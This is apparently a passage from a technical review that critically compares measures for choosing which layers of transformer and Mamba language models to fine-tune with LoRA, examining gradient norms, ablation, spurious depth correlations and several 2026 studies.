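| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | +0.05 | not run | 61% |
| Mamba-130m | 24 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 | 30% |
| Mamba-370m | 48 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.35 | 29% |
| Mamba-790m | 48 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 | 9% |
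| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | +0.28 | +0.29 | not run | 7% |

Alignment was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, averaging −0.39. Bypassing the early layers did the most damage, but the late layers changed most in training. In Qwen3-8B, the last three blocks were among the five with the largest updates on eight of the ten tasks.

In the two largest transformers, alignment was close to zero. The first layer still accounted for about 60% of the ablation damage in both, but Qwen3-32B had a second group of large updates near the input, so the two rankings were no longer weighted towards opposite ends of the model. Qwen3-14B also had this second group, and its alignment of −0.06 was closer to the largest models' values than to the smaller models'.

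In the Mamba models, the middle layers changed most and the layers at both ends were the most necessary, but the two profiles overlapped enough to give positive correlations. RWKV6-3B, another model that carries a running summary instead of using attention, had an alignment of +0.54. Falcon-Mamba-7B had an alignment of −0.02, so not all Mamba-style models have a positive value.

Zamba2-2.7B, which mixes Mamba blocks with blocks that contain attention, had an overall alignment of +0.05. The attention blocks make up 17% of its layers and received 36% of the total LoRA update, but they accounted for only 10% of the ablation damage, which fits the contrast between the two families. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of block contain different matrices, and a matrix's size affects its norm.

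Full fine-tuning gave the same sign as LoRA in all 13 models that Abbes and colleagues retrained, including RWKV6-3B and Zamba2. The two methods' layer rankings agreed less in larger models, with the correlation between them falling from 0.96 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.39 in Qwen3-14B.

Leaving out the first layer slightly weakened most of the negative correlations. Rank correlation limits the influence of any single layer, whereas a layer that holds 89% of the total score could have dominated a Pearson correlation of the raw scores. If one layer ranks first on one measure and last on the other, and the remaining layers are unrelated, the expected rank correlation for n layers is −3/(n + 1), or −0.10 for 28 layers. Removing the first layer from the two 28-layer Qwen3 models changed their correlations by 0.09 and 0.07, close to that size. For Qwen3-0.6B, the change was more than a third of the original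 correlation.

The choice of matrices made a larger difference. LoRA updates only some matrices, while bypassing a layer removes all of it, so Abbes and colleagues repeated the comparison with both measures restricted to attention or to the feed-forward network. The correlations were −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for the feed-forward network in Llama-3.1-8B, and −0.07 and +0.15 in Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation is negative across whole layers, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not clearly negative within either sub-layer.

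Abbes and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why ablation damage concentrates in the early layers. Suppose the first layer's output is at least κ times as large as any other layer's, and each later block changes a small disturbance by at most a fraction β of its size. For L layers, the theorem guarantees that the early half accounts for at least

κ / (κ + L(1 + β)ᴸ)

of the total damage. With L = 32, β = 0.1 and κ = 10, this is 10/(10 + 676), or 0.015. An even split would give 0.5, so a guarantee of 1.5% says almost nothing. To guarantee half of the damage, κ would have to be about 676. The other half of the argument, that updates concentrate in the late layers, is an assumption of the theorem and not a result. The evidence for negative alignment is therefore the measurements.

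### Where the cheap measures fall

Abbes and colleagues then correlated each of the other measures with the same two rankings. The averages for transformers were:

| Measure | Correlation with plasticity | Correlation with necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | −0.66 | +0.47 |
| Resnorm | −0.89 | +0.46 |
| Activation norm | +0.84 | −0.35 |
| TELL-TALE | +0.65 | −0.32 |
| ShapLoRA | +0.22 | −0.08 |

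Ranking a transformer's layers by activation norm mostly selects the layers that fine-tuning changes most, while ranking them by gradient norm or resnorm mostly selects those it changes least. None of the five measures closely tracks how necessary a layer is.

Some measures may correlate with necessity only because they correlate with plasticity. In that case, a measure's correlation with necessity would be roughly its correlation with plasticity times −0.39, the average alignment between plasticity and necessity. This gives −0.33 for activation norm and −0.09 for ShapLoRA, almost exactly the reported values. For gradient norm it gives +0.26, well below the reported +0.47, so gradients seem to carry some information about necessity that plasticity does not. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over different models and tasks.

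Curvature could explain this. Abbes and colleagues found that their Fisher score, which approximates curvature, rose with necessity and fell with plasticity in the transformers they examined. But that score is nearly the same measurement as the gradient norm, so the result isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

The comparison does not include exact Shapley values, because Zhao and colleagues' ShapLoRA score is only inspired by them. It is therefore still unknown how well activation or gradient norms track the Shapley values of these models.

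### Activation norm or layer number?

Abbes and colleagues describe activation norm in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They list it with gradient norm and resnorm as a signal that needs no training. But when they explain the correlations, they say that measures taken on the pretrained model tend to correlate more with necessity, while measures that use the course of fine-tuning, or the activations after it, tend to correlate more with plasticity. Activation norm is an exception to this pattern if they measured it on the pretrained model, but if they measured it on the fine-tuned model, an engineer couldn't use it to choose layers before training.

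The ranking might be similar in either case, because activation norms tend to rise with depth both before and after fine-tuning. A 2023 Alignment Forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, reports this growth for a range of models and prompts, at about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2-XL. At that rate, the norm grows about fourfold over 32 layers, and ranking layers by norm just orders them by depth.

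Other activation norms can also vary with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that later blocks can enlarge their outputs to match the growing residual stream. *LayerRoPE* examined the learned scale in the normalisation step of 16 language models and found that its size and direction changed with depth, and that about 99% of its dimensions followed a shared path from layer to layer.

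Resnorm has a similar problem because it is the gradient norm divided by a measure of activation size, which rose with depth in the GPT-2 models of Xu and colleagues. If the gradient norm is nearly flat across layers, as Abbes and colleagues found, dividing it by a rising activation norm roughly reverses the activation ranking. The two measures do have almost opposite correlations in the table above (−0.89 and +0.46 for resnorm, +0.84 and −0.35 for activation norm), so they look more like one trend than two separate findings.

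Adding the layer's number as another measure would be a simple test. If the number also correlated with plasticity at about +0.84, there would be no reason to compute the activations.

### Profiles that hardly change between tasks

A measure that picks out the layers for a particular task should give different profiles for different tasks. Abbes and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions and 0 when they are at right angles. For each model, they took the least similar pair among the ten tasks:

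| Model family | Gradient norm | Ablation | LoRA update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 0.96–0.99 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Mamba | 0.998 (one model) | 0.80–0.95 | 0.82–0.94 |

Even the least similar tasks had nearly proportional gradient profiles. Abbes and colleagues suggest that gradient norms in a pretrained model reflect the mixture of activations from its training data more than what the task requires. In transformers, update sizes varied only slightly more across tasks than gradients did, although the updates come from training on each task separately.

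However, cosine similarity can be high even when the ranking of layers changes. Suppose five layers have gradient norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on one task and the same values in reverse order on another. The rankings are opposite, but the cosine similarity is 0.96, which is also the lowest value for any transformer's gradients. All the scores are positive and nearly equal, so the part that the two tasks share outweighs the part that differs, and the closer the scores are to each other, the less the cosine similarity reflects their order.

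A single large score has the same effect on ablation profiles. Suppose the first layer accounts for 94% of the damage on two tasks, as it does on average in Qwen3-1.7B, and the remaining 6% falls on one layer for the first task and a different layer for the second. The two profiles have nothing in common beyond the first layer, but their cosine similarity is 0.996. The reported minimum similarity of 1.000 for Qwen3-1.7B is therefore very weak evidence about its other 27 layers. Spearman correlations between tasks would have been more informative for selecting layers by rank.

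### Why depth profiles correlate so easily

The standard deviation of 0.17 for random orderings of 36 layers applies only if each layer is an independent observation. But neighbouring layers resemble each other, and *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effective number of independent observations in such comparisons can be as low as three to five. With four, the standard deviation would be 0.58, and the −0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B would be only about one standard deviation from zero. Averaging over ten tasks adds little information, because the profiles for different tasks are so similar.

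The agreement among models is better evidence than any single correlation. If the sign of each correlation were random, all eight transformers up to 14B would have negative correlations one time in 256. But these models come from only two families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training, so they provide fewer than eight independent tests.

Shared trends are a larger problem than small samples. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule found that, from 1866 to 1911, the proportion of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. Both declined over the period, but neither caused the other. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reanalyses this example. More recently, *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence* (2022) reported a median correlation of 0.91 (ignoring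 the sign) between gender inequality and 217 series of yearly meat production.

Using ranks doesn't solve the problem, because two series that rise at every step have a Spearman correlation of exactly 1 whatever they measure. Unrelated series can also correlate strongly without a steady trend. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in 2017 that the ordinary correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, however long the walks are, and *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) treats the same question for ranks. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) explains that a correlation can pass a significance test that allows for the similarity of neighbouring values and still be spurious if both series are simple trends in one direction.

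A researcher can reduce the effect of depth with a partial correlation. If ρₓᵧ is the Spearman correlation between measures X and Y, and ρₓ_d and ρᵧ_d are their correlations with the layer's number, the partial correlation is

(ρₓᵧ − ρₓ_d · ρᵧ_d) / √((1 − ρₓ_d²)(1 − ρᵧ_d²)).

This is the correlation that remains after subtracting a straight-line trend with depth from both sets of ranks. Suppose two invented measures give these scores to a model of eight layers:

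| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure X | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Measure Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

X and Y both rise with depth, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93, and their correlation with each other is 0.69. After controlling for depth, their partial correlation is −0.95. Wherever X is above its trend, Y is at or below its own. Using X as a proxy for Y would therefore give the correct overall trend across layers, but would usually give the wrong order for two neighbouring layers.

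Suppose, hypothetically, that activation norm had a correlation of 0.95 with depth, and update size had one of 0.88. Depth alone would then produce a correlation of 0.84 between activation norm and update size, which is the value that Abbes and colleagues report. By the same formula, the partial correlation controlling for depth would be about 0.03. The actual partial correlation can be calculated from the per-layer scores, which they have released.

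Partialling out depth removes a straight trend but not a peak in the middle of the network, which would need an extra term such as the square of the layer's number. When a measure follows depth almost perfectly, mostly noise remains. A partial correlation of zero means that the layer's number would have predicted importance as well as the measure did. The measure can still be useful, because depth may be a real reason why a layer matters.

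Comparing tasks within one model would be a stricter test. For each measure, a researcher would subtract a layer's average rank over all tasks from its rank on each task, then correlate the remainders across measures. This would remove the effect of the layer's fixed properties, including depth, and test whether a layer that ranks higher than usual on activation norm for one task also changes more than usual when fine-tuned on that task.

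### Training only the most or least plastic layers

Correlations with plasticity are useful to an engineer only if plastic layers behave differently when trained. Abbes and colleagues tested whether the choice of layers affects how easily a model forgets. They fine-tuned either the most plastic or the least plastic layers on one task, then fine-tuned the same layers on a second task. The forgetting ratio is the model's perplexity on the first task after the second round of training, divided by its perplexity on that task before the second round.

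| Model | Forgetting ratio, most plastic | Forgetting ratio, least plastic | Perplexity before second task, most plastic | Perplexity before second task, least plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.67 | 2.19 | 2.01 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.86 | 2.57 | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83 | 2.67 | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.66 | 2.22 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 2.18 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
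| All five | 3.24 | 2.33 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

In the transformers, training the most plastic layers led to significantly more forgetting. In the state-space models, the ratios were 2.11 and 2.00, too close to distinguish. Abbes and colleagues explain that training a transformer on successive tasks changes the same few late layers, so later updates partly overwrite earlier ones.

The least plastic layers also learned the first task less well, so they had less to forget. Abbes and colleagues argue that a 17% difference in initial perplexity can't explain a 39% difference in forgetting. But much of the 39% comes from Qwen3-0.6B, and the average difference in the other four models is about 20%. Multiplying each model's forgetting ratio by its initial perplexity gives a rough estimate of its final perplexity on the first task. By this estimate, the most plastic layers ended slightly worse in Llama-3.2-3B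 and Qwen3-8B and slightly better in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The difference was large only in Qwen3-0.6B, at about 12.8 against 6.0.

The placement experiments, which compared adapters in the top and bottom sixths of the layers, tested the rankings more directly. Abbes and colleagues used rank-8 adapters and 300 training steps. The table gives the number of tasks on which the top layers did better in a single-seed comparison, along with the average difference in accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks, in percentage points:

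| Ranking | Qwen3-8B, tasks won (of 7) | Qwen3-8B, accuracy difference | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks won (of 7) | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | 4 | −2.2 | 3 | −7.8 |
| Ablation | 3 | −6.9 | 4 | +3.8 |
| Gradient norm | 5 | −1.1 | 4 | +4.7 |
| Resnorm | 3 | +5.2 | 4 | +1.1 |
| TELL-TALE | 2 | −3.1 | 1 | −3.8 |
| ShapLoRA | 3 | −5.5 | 3 | +4.2 |
| Random | 4 | not reported | 4 | not reported |

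Each ranking won at most one more task than a random ranking did. Over three seeds, random rankings won about 57% of the comparisons on Qwen3-8B and 63% on Llama-3.1-8B. With 20 to 30 comparisons, chance would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points, so these figures are consistent with chance. Winning 60% of comparisons therefore does not show that a measure's ranking works. On Qwen3-14B, a random ranking produced an accuracy difference of 2.1 points, as large as several of the differences in the table.

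Some results for individual tasks were consistent. On Qwen3-8B, the most plastic layers gave lower perplexity on HumanEval (1.13 against 1.41), while the least plastic layers gave lower perplexity on PIQA (4.46 against 9.80). The most plastic layers did worse than the least plastic layers on PIQA in all three seeds. The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion for a task. For LongBench, ranking by update size picked the better end in nine of the ten transformers, while ranking by ablation did so in two. For SQuAD, the counts were three and nine.

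The results also depend on how performance is scored. For Qwen3-14B, the most plastic layers won seven or eight of the ten tasks per seed in one set of results, but only two or four in another. This is probably because the first set used the loss and the second used each task's own score. With each task's own score, the most plastic layers won only 23% of comparisons in Llama models and 29% in Qwen3 models, over budgets from 8% to 31% of the layers. If activation norm picks nearly the same layers, it may do no better, but these results don't include a direct test of it.

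The placement experiments are also limited because, on tasks where fine-tuning lowers the score, they measure only which placement does less harm. On WinoGrande, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.6% before fine-tuning to 64.8% with adapters in its most plastic layers and 70.3% with adapters in its least plastic ones. Qwen3-14B with adapters in every layer beat the unadapted model on only three of the ten tasks with one seed and two with another.

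## Whether choosing layers by a proxy improves fine-tuning

A layer ranking can predict update size or ablation damage and still be useless for placing adapters. In the placement experiments of Abbes and colleagues, for example, random rankings did about as well as measured ones. A convincing test of a placement proxy has several requirements, each of which rules out a different explanation for an apparent gain:

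| Requirement | What could explain the gain otherwise |
|---|---|
| Fix the rule before training | Luck. If five useless proxies each have an independent 50% chance of beating a random choice, at least one will do so 97% of the time |
| Use a new model or task | The rule may fit peculiarities of the models that inspired it |
| Compare with several random sets of layers | A few adapters may be enough wherever they go |
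| Compare with the same budget spread over all layers | Any concentrated choice may be worse than not choosing |
| Compare with the last k layers | The proxy may simply rise with depth |
| Keep the budget equal | The chosen layers may have had more parameters or more training |
| Repeat with several seeds | If scores vary by one point between seeds, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.8 |

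An equal budget can mean the same number of layers, trainable parameters or hours of training, and matching one of these doesn't match the others. Comparisons can also be mismatched when a method selects individual entries of an adapter. The gradient of LoRA's A matrix is zero at the start, so ranking by initial gradient selects only entries of B, while a random choice from both matrices also includes entries of A. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) corrects this by drawing the same number of random entries from B alone. In that comparison, the random choice led to less forgetting than the gradient-based one.

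### Aletheia

*Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) reports favourable results for 14 models from eight families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The method runs five batches of task data through the pretrained model, adds up the gradient norms of each layer's weights, and puts adapters only in the half of the layers with the highest totals. The main comparison is with ordinary LoRA on every layer. Both methods train for 200 steps on instruction-following examples, with three seeds per model.

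Saket timed ten of the models. Aletheia was faster in all 30 paired runs, with savings of 15.8% to 27.8% per model and an average of 23.1%. Saket attributes the savings to having fewer adapters to compute, since the frozen layers still process every token. Training any other half of the layers would remove just as many adapters and should save about as much time. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) is therefore evidence that training fewer adapters is faster, but not that the gradient probe picked the right layers.

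The choice of layers can affect training speed because backpropagation can stop at the lowest adapter. In *AQLoRA* (2026), adapting only the top 70% of the layers made training about 10% faster, and stopping the backward pass early added another 5.6%. This extra saving depends on how deep the chosen layers are, not on how relevant they are to the task.

Saket tested the quality of the ten timed models on 200 questions from MMLU. Aletheia's scores ranged from 2.2 points below ordinary LoRA's to 1.8 points above, and were 0.1 points higher on average. The test is coarse because a score of 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, although using the same questions for both methods reduces the error in the difference. Before fine-tuning, three of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to lose on this test. Saket later traced one of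 these three scores, for Llama-3.1-70B, to a loading error.

The loss on held-out text is a more sensitive measure. In a separate comparison, Saket gave Aletheia 250 steps instead of 200, to use up the time it had saved:

| Model | Loss, all layers | Loss, Aletheia | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.311 | 0.368 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.309 | 0.354 | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.648 | 0.716 | 10% |

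LoRA on every layer took about the same training time as LoRA on the layers chosen by gradient, and it reached a lower loss in all three models. Saket gives more weight to the benchmark scores, which were not clearly lower with the chosen layers, though two of the evaluations for Llama-3.1-8B did not finish. The experiments don't include a random half of the layers or the last half, so they can't show whether the gradient ranking led to a lower or higher loss than another choice would have.

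Saket lists an affiliation with Royal Fenice Kft, a company in Budapest, and distributes the method as a software package, which gives the author an interest in a favourable result. However, the package is free and open-source, and its documentation, Aletheia Protocol's *Aletheia-LoRA*, claims only more efficient training with limited forgetting. It explicitly states that it doesn't promise better quality on every model.

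### GRASS

Aletheia measures gradients once, before training. GRASS, a method from Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, keeps measuring them as training proceeds. It doesn't use LoRA. Instead, it trains all the weights of a few layers at a time, usually two, and freezes the others. After 25 steps it draws a new set of layers, with probabilities

pₗ = exp(mₗ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ).

Here mₗ is the root-mean-square gradient of layer l's weights, averaged over recent steps, and τ controls how strongly the draw favours layers with large gradients. GRASS measures gradients for the first 150 steps without changing any weights. After that it updates mₗ for the layers it is training and keeps the old values for the frozen ones.

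LISA, an earlier method that draws layers with equal probability, provides a random baseline. Tian and colleagues also tested a version of GRASS that keeps its initial probabilities for the whole run. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems:

| Model | Equal probabilities (LISA) | Initial gradients only | Updated gradients (GRASS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 33.6 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
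| Gemma-2B | 56.5 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

Sampling layers according to their initial gradients gave a worse result than sampling them with equal probabilities on one model, a better result on another and the same result on the third. Updated gradients did better than equal probabilities on all three models, and on eight common-sense tests, where the advantage was 0.7 to 1.3 points. The abstract's gain of "up to 4.38 points" is over rank-128 LoRA on TinyLlama, not over sampling with equal probabilities.

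Part of GRASS's advantage over LISA probably comes from drawing new layers less often, every 25 steps instead of every 10. When Tian and colleagues ran GRASS on LLaMA2-7B with an interval of 10, it scored 57.1 on the arithmetic problems, and its lead over LISA fell from 3.0 points to about 0.6. The two methods also used different learning rates on these problems. Results from three seeds varied by no more than 0.24 points, so even the smaller lead could be real, but it isn't clear that using gradients to choose layers caused it.

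The number of layers mattered at least as much as the sampling rule. Training eight layers at a time instead of two raised LLaMA2-7B's score from 59.6 to 62.3, above the 60.5 for full fine-tuning. Measuring the gradients took only 2% of the training time for LLaMA2-7B and 6% for TinyLlama.

### Reinforcement learning

Sawant used gradient norms to decide how much rank each layer should have when training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Every layer kept an adapter. In the proportional allocation, a layer's rank was its share of the total gradient norm multiplied by the total rank, 896, and rounded to a multiple of four. Sawant tested each allocation on 200 problems:

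| Allocation | Range of ranks | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32 | 149 | 74.5% |
| Proportional to gradient norm | 20–40 | 140 | 70.0% |
| Random | 16–48 | 135 | 67.5% |
| Proportional, with 70% of the total rank | 12–31 | 130 | 65.0% |
| No adapters | none | 132 | 66.0% |

Sawant proposes two mechanisms for the drop from 74.5% to 70.0%. One is that gradient magnitudes are nearly flat across layers. The layer with the largest gradient had 4.68% of the total and the layer with the smallest had 2.15%, a ratio of 2.17. If every layer contributes to learning, there are no idle layers from which to take rank. Sawant contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, claiming that the results of Shi and colleagues imply a ratio well above 10 there. But their method, ILA, learns a mask over the updates and doesn't rank layers by gradient norm, and Abbes and colleagues found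 nearly flat gradient profiles on supervised tasks. The flatness may therefore have little to do with reinforcement learning.

The other proposed mechanism is amplification, the feedback loop between rank and gradient size. Under the proportional allocation, the ratio between the largest and smallest gradients grew from 2.17 to 3.00. LoRA gradients grow with the square root of rank, so ranks of 40 and 20 should widen the ratio by a factor of 1.41, to 3.07, which is close to the measured value. For the smaller allocation, the same calculation gives 3.49, and Sawant measured 3.57. Amplification could distort the allocation in a method that repeatedly reassigns rank according to gradient norms, but the ranks here stayed fixed during each run, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell.

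The drop of nine problems might also be noise, since the difference between two independent scores like these has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Sawant used one seed and calls the result preliminary. All four allocations reached nearly the same reward in training, and the gap appeared only on the test problems. Sawant describes the random control as a reshuffling of the proportional ranks, but its ranks run from 16 to 48 instead of 20 to 40. The wider spread could explain its lower score, so that score is weak evidence that the gradient ranking contained useful information.

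Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, found that gradients can be a very good guide under GRPO. They froze A, trained only a small number of entries in B, and chose those entries either at random or by the size of their average gradient before training. They compared GRPO on GSM8K with supervised training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, which they evaluated on seven benchmarks:

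| Model and training | Before training | Random entries | Largest average gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supervised | 68.7 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 82.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 |

The difference seems to come from how consistent the gradients are. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between gradients at different training steps was 0.76 in supervised training and 0.04 under GRPO. Almost any set of entries can build up a useful update if the gradients keep pointing the same way. When they keep changing direction, most entries move back and forth, and a random choice is likely to miss the few that make progress because their gradient is consistent.

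Sawant redistributed rank among layers that all had adapters, whereas Sehanobish and Lovering selected about 10,000 of 20 million adapter parameters when training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. With so few parameters, the choice of which to train can determine whether the model learns at all. Their selection matched full LoRA on the same benchmark Sawant used, which casts doubt on whether Sawant's layers ran out of capacity. The comparison isn't exact, because Sawant started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, which already solved 66% of the problems.

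### Repairing errors from noisy text

Labiosa and colleagues tested a gradient proxy on a more specialised task, using adapters to repair the mistakes models make when a question contains errors. They corrupted GSM8K questions in six ways, including typos, scanning errors and homophones, and trained rank-4 adapters, each covering about five neighbouring layers, to produce the correct solutions. They measured effectiveness as the change in accuracy on corrupted questions relative to the model without an adapter.

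The gradient score was the average gradient norm of a layer's query and value matrices, measured on 50 clean problems. Its correlation with adapter effectiveness across layers was +0.54 in Phi-3.5, −0.71 in Llama-3-8B and −0.59 in Mistral-7B. A rule based on these results would have to favour layers with large gradients in Phi-3.5 and layers with small gradients in the other two models. The correlations are also weak evidence because the effective sample was only three to five independent layers.

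Labiosa and colleagues then made a prediction for a new model. Gradient norm, together with a measure of how evenly the singular values of the weights are spread, favoured layers 8 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B (counting from 0). They recorded this choice before training adapters across the model. The table gives the change in accuracy on corrupted questions, in percentage points, averaged over three seeds:

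| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst window | Deepest window | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

The window that the proxy favoured in Qwen was the worst of those they tested. However, they had derived the proxy from a faulty evaluation, which cut off answers after 100 tokens and scored unfinished solutions as empty. When they allowed longer answers, one Phi-3.5 adapter went from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 3.5. The failed prediction shows how a correlation found after the fact can lead to a harmful choice, but it doesn't show that gradient norms would fail if researchers calibrated them on correct scores.

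Labiosa and colleagues attribute the failure of early and middle adapters to what they call cascade disruption, in which an adapter changes the input to every later layer, even when the question is clean and needs no repair. They compared adapted and unadapted models on clean questions and found no difference before the adapted window, but a difference that persisted through all the layers after it. The total difference was largest for the earliest windows, and windows with more disruption tended to have worse accuracy.

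This account fits the good results of the deepest windows but not the whole pattern. On this account, layers 0 to 4 should have done the most damage, but middle windows did more in all three models. Adding up disruption across all later layers also favours the paper's conclusion. In a 32-layer model, a window ending at layer 4 has 27 layers after it and a window ending at layer 31 has none, so early windows would have larger totals even if the disruption per layer were the same. The correlations between disruption and accuracy ranged from −0.43 to −0.66, but each used only six windows, and none was statistically significant.

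The task limits how far the results apply, because these models could already solve most of the clean problems. An adapter could therefore improve their accuracy only a little but reduce it a lot. No window improved accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and adapting every layer also reduced accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 14 points. On MMLU, where the model gives a short answer instead of a long solution, most changes were close to zero and the largest was −1.8. Labiosa and colleagues recommend the deepest window as a default, but only as the least harmful choice for this kind of repair.

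### Where proxies helped, made no difference or did harm

Other comparisons suggest that the deepest layers are not a safe default for ordinary fine-tuning. In *AQLoRA*, adapting every layer gave an accuracy of 75.6%, while adapting only the top 70% gave 71.2%. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a single adapter near the start of the network. Its method, DomLoRA, places the adapter in the feed-forward matrix that is expected to receive the most gradient at the first step. That matrix was in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, counting from 0. The location was the same across four datasets, so it reflects the pretrained model more than the task.

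DomLoRA scored 61.8 on the Llama model, averaged over six benchmarks and three seeds, compared with 58.2 for LoRA on every layer. The two methods differ in the number of adapters as well as their location. Labiosa and colleagues also found that adapting every layer did more harm than adapting a few, so some of DomLoRA's gain may come from changing the model less.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) found no detectable difference in accuracy between choosing layers by activation and choosing them at random. It placed adapters in eight of the 36 layers of Qwen 2.5 3B and tested the model on a scheduling task. Accuracy was 39.8% for layers chosen by activation and 40.7% for random layers, with standard deviations of about three points. The activation method chose layers 28 to 35, which are the last eight, so the experiment also compared random with last-k placement. Training times for the two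 choices differed by only about 2%, which supports the view that Aletheia's speed comes from the number of adapters.

Measures that require some initial fine-tuning have had mixed results. Billa placed adapters in the layers whose activations had changed most in earlier fine-tuning. On Mamba, this beat random placement in five of six comparisons, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. On BERT-base, it beat random placement for only one of three objectives. Spreading the same number of parameters over all the layers usually beat both methods.

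*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* reports a clearer gain for its ablation-based score. When 12 of 36 layers were adapted, choosing them by this score gave a perplexity on Chinese instructions 25% lower than random layers, 12% lower than the first 12 and 18% lower than the last 12. The relative gain over random layers was largest at this number of layers. The figures imply a perplexity of about 12.3 with the chosen layers, compared with 5.75 when every layer had an adapter, so choosing layers well made up for only part of the loss from adapting fewer of them.

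The studies that compare a proxy with another choice at the same budget fall into three groups:

| Result | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Very few trainable parameters and inconsistent gradients | Sehanobish and Lovering, under GRPO |
| | Gradients measured repeatedly during training | Tian and colleagues, though other settings explain part of the gain |
| | A third of the layers adapted, chosen by ablation | *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* |
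| Little or no difference | Supervised training with consistent gradients | Sehanobish and Lovering, in most supervised tests |
| | Activation-based choice of eight layers | *Beyond Static Snapshots* |
| Harmed | Initial gradients kept for the whole run | Tian and colleagues, on TinyLlama but not on the two larger models |
| | Rule carried over from other models | Labiosa and colleagues, on Qwen2.5-7B |
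| | Rank moved away from layers with small gradients | Sawant, within the margin of error |

The table omits Aletheia because Saket did not compare it with a different choice of the same number of layers. Dawadikar and colleagues didn't make this comparison for Act-LoRA either. *AQLoRA* does, and both its Act-LoRA baseline and random layers did better than layers chosen by weight density. But it describes that baseline as a ranking by weight norm, so the result may not apply to activation norms. COBRA combines gradients with a second score, and the Layer Card relies on measured performance, so their gains don't support choosing layers by raw gradient norm.
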